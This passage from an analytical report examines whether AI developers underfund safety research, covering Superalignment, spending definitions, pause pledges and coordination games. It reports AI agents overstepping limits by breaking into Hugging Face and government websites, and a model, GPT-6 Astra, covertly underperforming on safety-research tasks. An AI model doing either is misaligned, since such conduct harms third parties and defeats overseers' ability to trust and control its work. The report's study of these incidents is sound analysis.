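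The filing also allows a rough estimate of Anthropic's staff. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports revenue of $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and revenue per employee of $6.6 million over the last 12 months. Dividing $33 billion by $6.6 million gives 5,000 employees, but the true number is probably somewhat higher because the per-employee figure includes an extra quarter's revenue.

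Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic downplays its willingness to pay real costs for safety. A company trying to sell shares has an obvious reason to do that. Mowshowitz also puts Anthropic's funds at $131 billion, so a shortage of money probably isn't limiting its safety research.

The best figures for computing power come from outside the companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for five developers at the end of 2025, measured as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip.

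| Developer | Estimate (millions of H100s) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

These totals include the chips used to serve customers. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its computing power to serve customers and the other half for research and development. If safety research took 1% of OpenAI's total computing power, it would take about 2% of the computing power for research and development, and OpenAI could report either figure in a press release.

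### The Superalignment pledge

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) announced a new team, led by chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, that would try to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In an unusually specific promise, OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. It treated safety work on existing products as separate, and it planned to share the team's results widely, partly to make other companies' models safer.

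The pledge therefore covered the kind of research that Richard Nelson and Kenneth Arrow expected firms to neglect. The research would not improve any product in the near future, and it was meant to benefit rivals.

The promise was also vague. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips by July 2023. If it meant to give the team 20% of them in each of the four years, the team would have had 20,000 chips throughout. If it meant 20% in total over the four years, the team might have had 5% a year, or 5,000 chips. OpenAI could even have provided 1% or 2% a year for three years and left most of the promise to the fourth. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites one person familiar with the team's work as saying that OpenAI never explained which it meant.

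On any of these readings, the team seems to have received much less than it expected. Kahn spoke to six people who knew its work, and all said it never got close to 20%. It received a share of the regular quarterly budget, and senior managers routinely rejected its requests for extra chips between budgets. According to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1–2% of computing power.

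Kahn's sources were anonymous, and they disagreed about when the shortage of computing power started. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members tried to remove Sam Altman as chief executive, while another said the team had been short of chips from the beginning. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. But the sources' central claim is supported by Leike, who wrote publicly when he resigned that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

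Epoch AI's estimates give an idea of how much computing power OpenAI pledged. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023, and 20% of that is about 20,600. (The pledge would have been larger if "secured" included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received.) The pledge was for a fixed amount, and by the end of 2025 OpenAI had 17 times as much computing power. Even if it had kept its promise generously, the team's 20,600 would by then have been only 1.2% of the total.

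Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned the remaining staff, about 25 people. Goldman (2024) cites a Bloomberg report that their work would become part of broader research efforts. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, describes OpenAI as preferring to spread these researchers through its research arm instead of keeping them isolated. Researchers who sit with the people building a model may get their methods used sooner, but they may also drift towards problems that affect the next product. Outsiders also no longer have a separate team whose budget they can ask about.

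Around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had also left by August 2024, according to Fortune (2024). An earlier article in Fortune (2024) names eight of them, including John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder. Schulman and Leike both joined Anthropic. Researchers who move to another developer may do as much safety research as before, so the departures are better evidence about OpenAI's priorities than about the total supply of safety research.

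OpenAI still had several technical safety teams in 2026, according to its answers to the Future of Life Institute. One works on automating alignment research, which was Superalignment's main goal. Mowshowitz reports in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that OpenAI fired three safety researchers that autumn, in the same week that David Robinson, who had led the writing of its safety reports, resigned in protest at how carelessly the industry was working. Without a staff count, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI has more or fewer safety researchers than in 2023.

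### Support for outside researchers

Developers also pay for research by people they don't employ. The index collected what it could find about this support.

| Developer | Money and credits | Training and access |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Usually $1,000 in credits for using its models | Funded four-month fellowships; mentors |
| OpenAI | $7.5 million to the Alignment Project; up to $1,000 in credits per researcher; $2 million for research on AI and mental health | Mentors |
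| Google DeepMind | Reportedly $5–15 million a year | Mentors; possible access to models for grant recipients |
| Meta | None found | Early access for outside testers |
| xAI | None found | None found |
| Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral, Z.ai | None found | Anyone can download their models |

The Google DeepMind figure may be unreliable because the index takes it from another organisation's website. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, set up the Alignment Project to fund independent research. A shared fund is a sensible way to pay for a public good because several donors can contribute, so none has to justify the whole cost.

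These amounts are small compared with what developers spend on computing power. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on it in 2026. At that rate, $7.5 million would cover about 80 minutes of spending. A researcher with $1,000 in credits can run many tests on an existing model but can't train a large one.

Some of the most useful support doesn't appear in these sums, such as access to unreleased models, which outside researchers couldn't buy. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that researchers from four organisations would study its models and safeguards from inside the company. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that one of them, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months. That is only two years of work for one person, but the six will be able to see training data and internal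 monitoring systems that no academic grant provides. Companies that let anyone download their models also help researchers study the models' internal calculations, although the same access helps people who want to remove the safeguards.

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, is a much larger source of money. It owned OpenAI shares worth about $130 billion in late 2025, and has promised $25 billion to cure diseases and make society more resilient to AI. In March 2026 it said it would invest at least $1 billion of this within a year, with AI resilience as a core focus. The money could transform independent safety research, but resilience also includes industry standards and testing, and the foundation has not said how much will go to research. This may not count as a developer's spending, because the foundation has a charitable purpose and doesn't need a commercial return.

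### What counts as safety spending

A developer can make its safety effort look several times larger by counting more kinds of work as safety. For example, an imaginary developer with 5,000 staff has 100 people studying how to control future systems, 150 testing models and building safeguards against misuse, 250 working on RLHF and 500 working on security.

| How the developer classifies the work | Safety staff | Share of all staff |
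|---|---|---|
| RLHF and security are both product work | 250 | 5% |
| RLHF is safety, security is product work | 500 | 10% |
| Security is safety, RLHF is product work | 750 | 15% |
| RLHF and security are both safety | 1,000 | 20% |

Somebody who worries only about the control of future systems would say 2%.

There is a reasonable case for each row. RLHF makes models behave as intended, but developers would now do it for the revenue alone. Security includes protecting a model from thieves who might use it for attacks, as well as keeping customers' files private, which any software company has to do. The Future of Life Institute made a different distinction in its survey, describing RLHF as immediate product safety and asking companies to distinguish this from fundamental research.

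Recent announcements are ambiguous in the same way. In August 2026 Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers, or 3% of its staff if it had about 5,000, to security, reliability and privacy. Counting all three as safety would show a jump in safety staff, but some of this work protects paying customers, who would have demanded it anyway. Its IPO filing also includes a $200 million commitment to work with governments on AI's economic and social effects, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. That is far more than the grants in the table above, but research on effects such as unemployment doesn't make models safer.

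The computing power a developer counts towards safety can include what its safeguards use every day, whether or not anyone is doing research. In *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, Constantin (2026) reports the company's figure for the monitoring it introduced after its agents broke into Hugging Face. If the monitoring adds 20% to the computing power used by the work it monitors, it takes a sixth of the combined total. OpenAI could then claim that the share it devotes to safety is not far below its 2023 pledge. But the pledge was for discovering new methods, whereas OpenAI provided this computing power for an existing method when it needed the safeguard to keep using its own models.

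For the question of underprovision, it is more useful to sort spending by who benefits than to argue over the word "safety".

### The value of the next dollar

Whether safety research is underprovided depends on what the next dollar spent on it would be worth to everyone together, so even if everyone agreed that developers spend only 1% of their budgets on it, this wouldn't prove that it is.

A hypothetical developer with a $10 billion budget spends $100 million, or 1%, on safety research. It has already funded every good idea its researchers have, and another $1 million would bring benefits worth only $600,000, so it spends slightly too much. A second developer spends 20% of an equally large budget but still spends too little, because it has rejected a $1 million project that would prevent $5 million of expected harm.

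Safety research can also grow while its share of a developer's resources falls. OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. If the computing power for safety research had grown fivefold over the same period, its share would have dropped by about 70%. Some of the added capacity went to answering customers' questions, and there is no reason for safety research to grow in proportion to their number.

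Decisions about particular projects are better evidence, because they concern additional spending. Managers at OpenAI rejected Superalignment's requests for more chips, and one of Kahn's sources said that this held back the team's more ambitious ideas, so the team still had things to try. Managers presumably thought that the chips would do more for the company elsewhere, and commercially they may well have been right. Such refusals are what one would expect if safety research were underprovided, but they do not prove that it is, because researchers nearly always want more equipment and the rejected projects might have failed.

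Grant applications are weaker evidence of the same sort. OpenAI's $2 million programme on AI and mental health attracted more than 1,000 applications, or less than $2,000 for each. The programme must have turned down most of them, but we can't tell from the number of applications how many deserved funding.

### Jones's estimate

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones asked what society should be willing to pay to reduce the risk, whoever does the work. He started from how Americans value smaller risks. Government agencies commonly use a value of about $10 million per life saved, based partly on the extra pay that people demand for dangerous jobs. At that value, a person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of death, which is more than a year's GDP per person in the United States. If the danger is spread over 20 years, the payment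 comes to roughly 5% of GDP each year.

Jones compared this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States in effect gave up about 4% of GDP to deal with a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from advanced AI is at least as large.

Willingness to pay sets only an upper limit on what society should spend, because the spending may not reduce the risk. Jones therefore built a model in which mitigation may or may not work, and varied its assumptions. In most of his scenarios, society should spend at least 1% of GDP a year, even if people care nothing about future generations.

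The logic is the same as in Samuelson's condition. If V is the value of a life and each person contributes x dollars, society should keep spending until

V × (fall in each person's risk of death per extra dollar of x) = 1.

If V is $10 million, the last dollar spent per person should reduce the risk by one in 10 million. For a population of 340 million, that means paying up to $340 million for each reduction of that size.

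A programme that spent 1% of American GDP would cost about $900 per person a year, or $9,000 over ten years. By the same arithmetic, that is worth paying if it lowers everyone's risk of death by 0.09 percentage points, ignoring people's preference for paying later. If AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone, the programme would need to remove about a tenth of that risk.

Nobody knows whether it would, because that depends on how hard alignment is and whether all developers would adopt the results. Estimates of the risk differ by a factor of a hundred or more. The value of a life, as estimated from dangerous jobs, may not apply to a disaster that kills everyone at once. Such a disaster could be worse than the same number of separate deaths because it would leave no survivors to support families or rebuild. A person who counts future generations would pay much more to prevent it.

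Jones's 1% of American GDP is about $300 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at close to $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026. Adding OpenAI's $50 billion brings the total to less than a third of Jones's figure. Technical safety research could hardly absorb $300 billion a year soon, because there aren't enough trained researchers. The figure makes more sense as a budget for everything that might reduce the risk, including slower development, whose cost would be lost output, as it was in the pandemic. Jones's estimate is a strong reason to think society should spend much more than it does, but it is not a target for developers' research budgets.

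### When outside money replaces a developer's own

If developers do too little safety research, governments and charities could pay for more. But some of that money may fund work the developers would have paid for themselves.

In the example from the start of the report, a unit of research costs $4 million and the marginal unit brings a developer 10 − q million dollars, so the developer buys 6 units. Suppose a charity pays for 2 units of the same research and gives the developer the results. The developer then buys only 4 more, because units beyond the sixth aren't worth their cost. The total is still 6, and the charity has in effect given the developer $8 million. To raise the total to 7, the charity would have to pay for all 7 units itself, spending $28 million to add one unit.

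Guest and colleagues advised charities to avoid research that mainly makes products more useful, because grants for it can replace money that developers would have spent themselves. Developers would not have funded research with no commercial use, so a grant for it does not replace any of their spending.

Displacement can save money by reducing duplicate research, even if it doesn't make anyone safer. If four competing developers each do the same 6 units of safety research in secret, and a charity spends $8 million to do and publish 2 of them, each developer can save $8 million, for a total of $32 million.

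Outside research can also lead developers to spend more. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to take up methods for controlling misaligned models once outsiders had shown that the methods were promising. In that case the outside money doesn't replace private research, because the developer would not have started that research without it.

Some people extend the displacement argument by saying that visible accidents make companies and governments more worried, and so more willing to spend on safety. Research that prevents small accidents may then delay the alarm that would have produced a larger effort, and leave total effort much the same in the long run. Developers' conduct in August 2026 fits the first step. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI accepted the cost of its new monitoring, and Anthropic moved its 150 engineers. The later steps are much more speculative. A small accident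 can hurt people, may not lead to a useful law, and doesn't guarantee that the next one will be small.

Displacement is hard to measure because nobody can observe what a developer would have spent without the grant. It probably also changes over time. Work on keeping agents inside their test environments had limited commercial appeal in early 2026, so a charity that funded it then was probably adding to total spending on it. By September the largest developers had strong reasons of their own to pay for it.

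### Research done by AI systems

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and then run many copies of it. If this works, safety research could become much cheaper, though it is less clear how that would affect underprovision.

In the same example, outsiders gain 6 − 0.5q million dollars from the marginal unit. If automation cuts the cost of a unit from $4 million to $1 million, the developer buys until 10 − q = 1, and the best quantity satisfies (10 − q) + (6 − 0.5q) = 1.

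| | A unit costs $4 million | A unit costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Units the developer buys | 6 | 9 |
| Best quantity | 8 | 10 |
| Developer's spending | $24 million | $9 million |

Cheaper research halves the shortfall but doesn't remove it. The developer spends less than half as much but does 50% more research, so anyone judging it by its budget would wrongly conclude that it had lost interest in safety. Staff counts would be misleading in the same way if AI systems did work that used to require people. This may already be starting, since Epoch AI finds that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents has recently been doubling about every month.

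The saving from automating safety research depends on how much checking the results need. Programmers can often test whether a program runs, but a subtle mistake in an argument that a model is safe is harder to find. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Mowshowitz reports an OpenAI test in which Astra completed about 10% of the required items when the task was described as safety research, but about 16% when a matching task was described as capabilities work. If results like this are common, people will have to check the research closely, and their time will become the main cost.

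Automation also makes other research cheaper. A developer that can run a thousand automated researchers has to choose between making its next model safer and making it more capable, because both uses need the same chips. As Leike pointed out, no customer compares prices for systems that do alignment research, but each chip used for safety is still unavailable for a product that could earn money. Superalignment was already losing the competition for chips when its researchers were human.

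## Safety commitments when rivals may not follow

A safety measure that wins customers is worth most to a developer whose rivals lack it. A coding agent that never deletes files stands out because other agents sometimes do, so its developer has no reason to wait for them to improve. But if the main benefit of a measure is a lower risk for everyone, careless rivals can keep the risk high and take the careful developer's customers, so the developer may refuse to act unless they do too.

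How developers word their safety pledges and what they give up to keep them are therefore evidence about who benefits from safety. Most of this evidence concerns delay, which Jan Leike counts as a form of alignment tax. A developer that stops training a model until its safeguards are ready loses sales, and loses more if its rivals carry on. The delay gives researchers time to finish the safeguards, though it isn't itself research.

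### The pledge Anthropic dropped

Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy, voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In 2024 Anthropic restated this promise, which applied regardless of what other developers did, as a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

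Anthropic removed it in a rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026. The company attributes the change to a "collective action problem" in the introduction to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). If one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

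Anthropic (2026) gave more reasons in a post on the same day. Its tests could not show clearly whether a model was dangerous enough to require the next set of protections. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could not make a strong argument that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. Slower laboratory studies ended only after more powerful models had come out. This uncertainty weakened Anthropic's case for action by other companies and governments, at a time when the American government cared more about competitiveness. A company acting alone might also be unable to provide the strictest protections. Anthropic cited a RAND report that found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

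The point about state hackers is weak evidence for the public-good claim, because a company that drops a promise it could not have kept is not free-riding. The argument about competition is much stronger evidence. According to Firstpost, Anthropic told Business Insider that its decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. If pausing to finish safeguards had been profitable in itself, more competition would have been a reason to keep the promise and advertise it.

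### What Anthropic still promises

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever happens from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

| What AI systems can do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for all leading developers |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep filters and other protections at least as strong as the current ones | Make a strong case that individuals and small teams are not significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
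| Help expert teams make new and far deadlier weapons | Apply similar protections to more uses, and advise governments | Make the same case for well-funded groups, with much stronger security against theft |
| Commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely | Report on its models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk | Make a strong case that the systems will not do this |
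| Greatly speed up AI research | Start ambitious security projects, log all important development work, test alignment and get an outside review | Make a strong case that even state-backed users and malicious staff could not cause a catastrophe, and that the models have no dangerous goals |

Anthropic expects to meet the recommendations on known weapons and on sabotage even if its rivals do not, though it does not guarantee this. Few customers pay for the filters against weapons, so sales alone do not explain a promise to keep them whatever rivals do. Their low cost helps explain it. Anthropic says it introduced its current protections "at reasonable costs", and it has since reduced the computing overhead of its filters to about 1%. It seems willing to protect the public alone unless that is expensive, in which case it seems to want rivals to do the same.

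An appendix to the policy covers cases in which Anthropic would still delay. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have an equally capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong case for safety or no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model is containing the risk, it will match their precautions and delay until it can do so. If a single competitor introduces a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay.

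None of these promises covers a close race against a careless rival, where a delay would hurt Anthropic most. In this respect, the policy resembles the leader's behaviour in Armstrong and colleagues' race model, where a team can be only as careful as its lead allows. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads the rewrite as replacing hard commitments with Anthropic's own judgement that the benefits exceed the risks. He still thinks withdrawing a promise openly is more honest than quietly breaking it later.

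In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause on their own if their models approached specified danger levels. Some cited conditions that depend on competitors. The institute's reviewers called this a "moving goalpost". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. That could have affected how harshly they judged the changes, but Anthropic's own documents confirm that it changed its pledge.

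By then Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had each said they could support a pause, but none of the companies had offered to go first. The institute found that in all three cases this support depended on several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on terms that others could verify.

### Refusing to pause and waiting for others

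A developer that will not pause alone may be unwilling to pause at all, or it may be willing if others do. Suppose two developers are deciding whether to pause for a few months, which would cost each $2 billion in delayed sales. If both pause, the lower risk of a disaster is worth $3 billion to each. If only one does, the lower risk is worth $0.5 billion to each, because the other's system is still dangerous. The developer that pauses alone also loses customers to its rival.

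| Developer's gain or loss | If a lone pause shifts $0.2 billion of sales | If a lone pause shifts $2 billion of sales |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | +$1 billion | +$1 billion |
| It pauses alone | −$1.7 billion | −$3.5 billion |
| Only its rival pauses | +$0.7 billion | +$2.5 billion |
| Neither pauses | 0 | 0 |

A developer would lose by pausing alone, whether few or many customers switch. If few switch, it does best to pause when its rival does, since $1 billion is more than $0.7 billion. Game theorists call this an assurance game. The developer only needs to be confident that its rival will pause, which with these numbers means at least 85% sure.

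If many customers switch, the developer does best when only its rival pauses, since $2.5 billion is more than $1 billion. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The developer would still sign an agreement to pause, because it does better if both pause than if neither does, but it would break the agreement unless somebody enforced it.

A developer that thought the risk was small, and so valued even a joint pause at only $1 billion, would refuse to take part on any terms. Mistral may be one, as the Future of Life Institute says the company's leaders play down the risk from advanced AI and sometimes dismiss it.

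A developer that says "we will pause if others do" is not refusing outright, but it could be in either an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. Both games involve underprovision, since the developers would be better off if they all paused. In an assurance game, inspectors who can confirm what each company is doing may be enough to bring about a joint pause, while a prisoner's dilemma needs a contract or a law with penalties.

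### Calls to slow down together

Employees of AI developers called for joint restraint in a letter in July 2026, and Anthropic's chief executive did the same on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that AI was speeding up its own development and that a more capable version of the agent swarm that broke into Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage within 6–12 months. He proposed three steps. Anthropic committed by itself only to the first, giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. The second, common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, requires other companies in democratic countries to take part, and the third requires agreement with authoritarian governments.

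Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would let developers do vital safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He came close to admitting that a developer slowing down alone would lose some of that advantage. He also noted that some kinds of coordination are legally difficult and need government support, probably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. A developer that waits for its rivals to slow down too may therefore have no lawful way to arrange it.

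Shortly before, Sam Altman had raised the idea of a voluntary joint pause with rival companies at an OpenAI staff meeting (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). He replied to Amodei that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's leader called the proposal a "Cold War playbook".

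OpenAI went further on 22 November, when its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on a capability ceiling and not exceed it until they can monitor their models better, as Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) reports. He suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting the next piece of a text. But developers calculate perplexity on different data, and a model can improve after its initial training without its perplexity changing. A company would therefore find it hard to tell from this measure alone whether its rivals were keeping to the ceiling.

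Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, followed on 30 November with an essay calling for shared standards. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes them as wanting progress to continue without putting more careful developers "at a competitive disadvantage". OpenAI made one offer of its own, to publish its models' progress in perplexity even though the figures are competitively sensitive.

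### Delays that developers accepted alone

While asking for joint action, OpenAI and Anthropic also delayed work without any agreement from their rivals.

| Decision | Date and length | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some of its training | August 2026, two weeks | The Hugging Face breach, and early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities |
| OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models | September 2026, end unclear | Safety and security work |
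| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Late September 2026, before a planned October release | Poor results in internal safety tests |
| Anthropic delays the initial training of its next model | From November 2026 to January 2027, at least six weeks | Protecting the model from theft and improving its alignment |

OpenAI announced the first pause on 18 August. Its post, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, describes stronger security, more monitoring and alignment research. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that the company moved resources towards safety. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI later said that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost" and that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards.

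A developer that paused only to protect the public would be supplying a public good on its own. But OpenAI had other reasons to pause. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* notes that the September pause directly followed a series of security failures, in which agents bypassed limits on internet access and entered government websites. OpenAI risked lawsuits and government intervention if it carried on as before. The American government had already intervened in June, when it ordered Anthropic to suspend a new model within days of its release, citing national security.

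The pause may also have cost less in the short term than it seemed to, if chips that had been training models could serve customers instead. Siddiqui reports that heavy use of Astra left OpenAI so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. The shortage may or may not have influenced the decision to pause.

The private-asset claim best explains OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. The model did not reliably stay within the limits of its authority, which would have made it hard to sell, and OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6 Astra in the meantime. Holding the model back protected OpenAI's sales as well as third parties, so the decision does not show how the company would treat a danger that only third parties faced.

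Anthropic's delay is harder to explain by immediate pressure. The company had halted some higher-risk training environments for several weeks in August, but Amodei said that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one prompted the six-week delay. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes him as calling it "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The company also promised to extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. Its policy no longer promises a delay in such a close race, so Anthropic did more than it had committed to.

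Part of the delay protects Anthropic's own property. A thief who copied a model's weights (its trained parameters) could misuse them, but could also sell or copy the company's most valuable product. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continues during the delay and will make up some of the lost time.

The timing has also made people suspicious. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after an offering that raised about $81 billion, and Amodei publicised the delay eleven days later. The hostile Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that nobody outside Anthropic can check the original date or the new one. It also points out that the company kept releasing products, including new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November.

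Some evidence suggests that the delay is real. Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus, where a false statement could bring legal penalties, and it warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. The shares rose about 7% on the morning the essay came out, but this doesn't show that investors thought the delay would cost nothing. Investors could have read about the delay a month earlier, and index funds were due to buy the shares that day.

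Anthropic may have sacrificed more in an earlier decision. In October Amodei wrote that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Mythos was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so releasing it could have harmed many people who were not customers. Liability and government pressure may have contributed to this decision too, but a company that cared only about immediate sales would have had a strong reason to release the model sooner.

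### Going first

A developer that acts alone can sometimes get others to follow. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that when people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". If he is right, Anthropic gets a private return in recruits, and the public gets safety from several companies instead of one.

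OpenAI's quick promise to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators is a good example. However, Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds that neither company has given evaluators the full access an employee has, because both have intellectual property to protect. This weakens the arrangement because, in the assurance game above, a developer has to be 85% sure that its rival has paused, and evaluators with partial access may not provide that much certainty.

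Anthropic's CEO, Amodei, proposes that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new leading model to develop more capable ones, to keep AI from improving itself too quickly. Anthropic itself will wait only 14 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*. Amodei calls the shorter wait an experiment and may lengthen it, so fear of rivals is not the only possible reason for the difference. But a partial wait is what one would expect if the delay is a public good that Anthropic values enough to supply in part.

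When a company offers to contribute to safety if its rivals do, its support for a binding law is a better test of that offer than another essay, because a law would make the rivals contribute. Amodei passes this test with his November proposals, which would require risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators and limits on pace. Tech Trenches points to a weaker draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in Congress in October. Under that bill, only the Commerce Department could have asked a court to halt a model, and only if the model posed an imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Anthropic may have changed its mind, or may have been asking for what it thought Congress would pass. OpenAI's November essay proposes no way to enforce its limits.

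A law could also serve the leading companies' commercial interests. A company that has just raised $81 billion can wait 60 to 90 days and pay a team of evaluators more easily than a start-up trying to catch up. Anthropic could therefore gain from the rules it recommends even if they slowed its own research, and those rules could still make the public safer.
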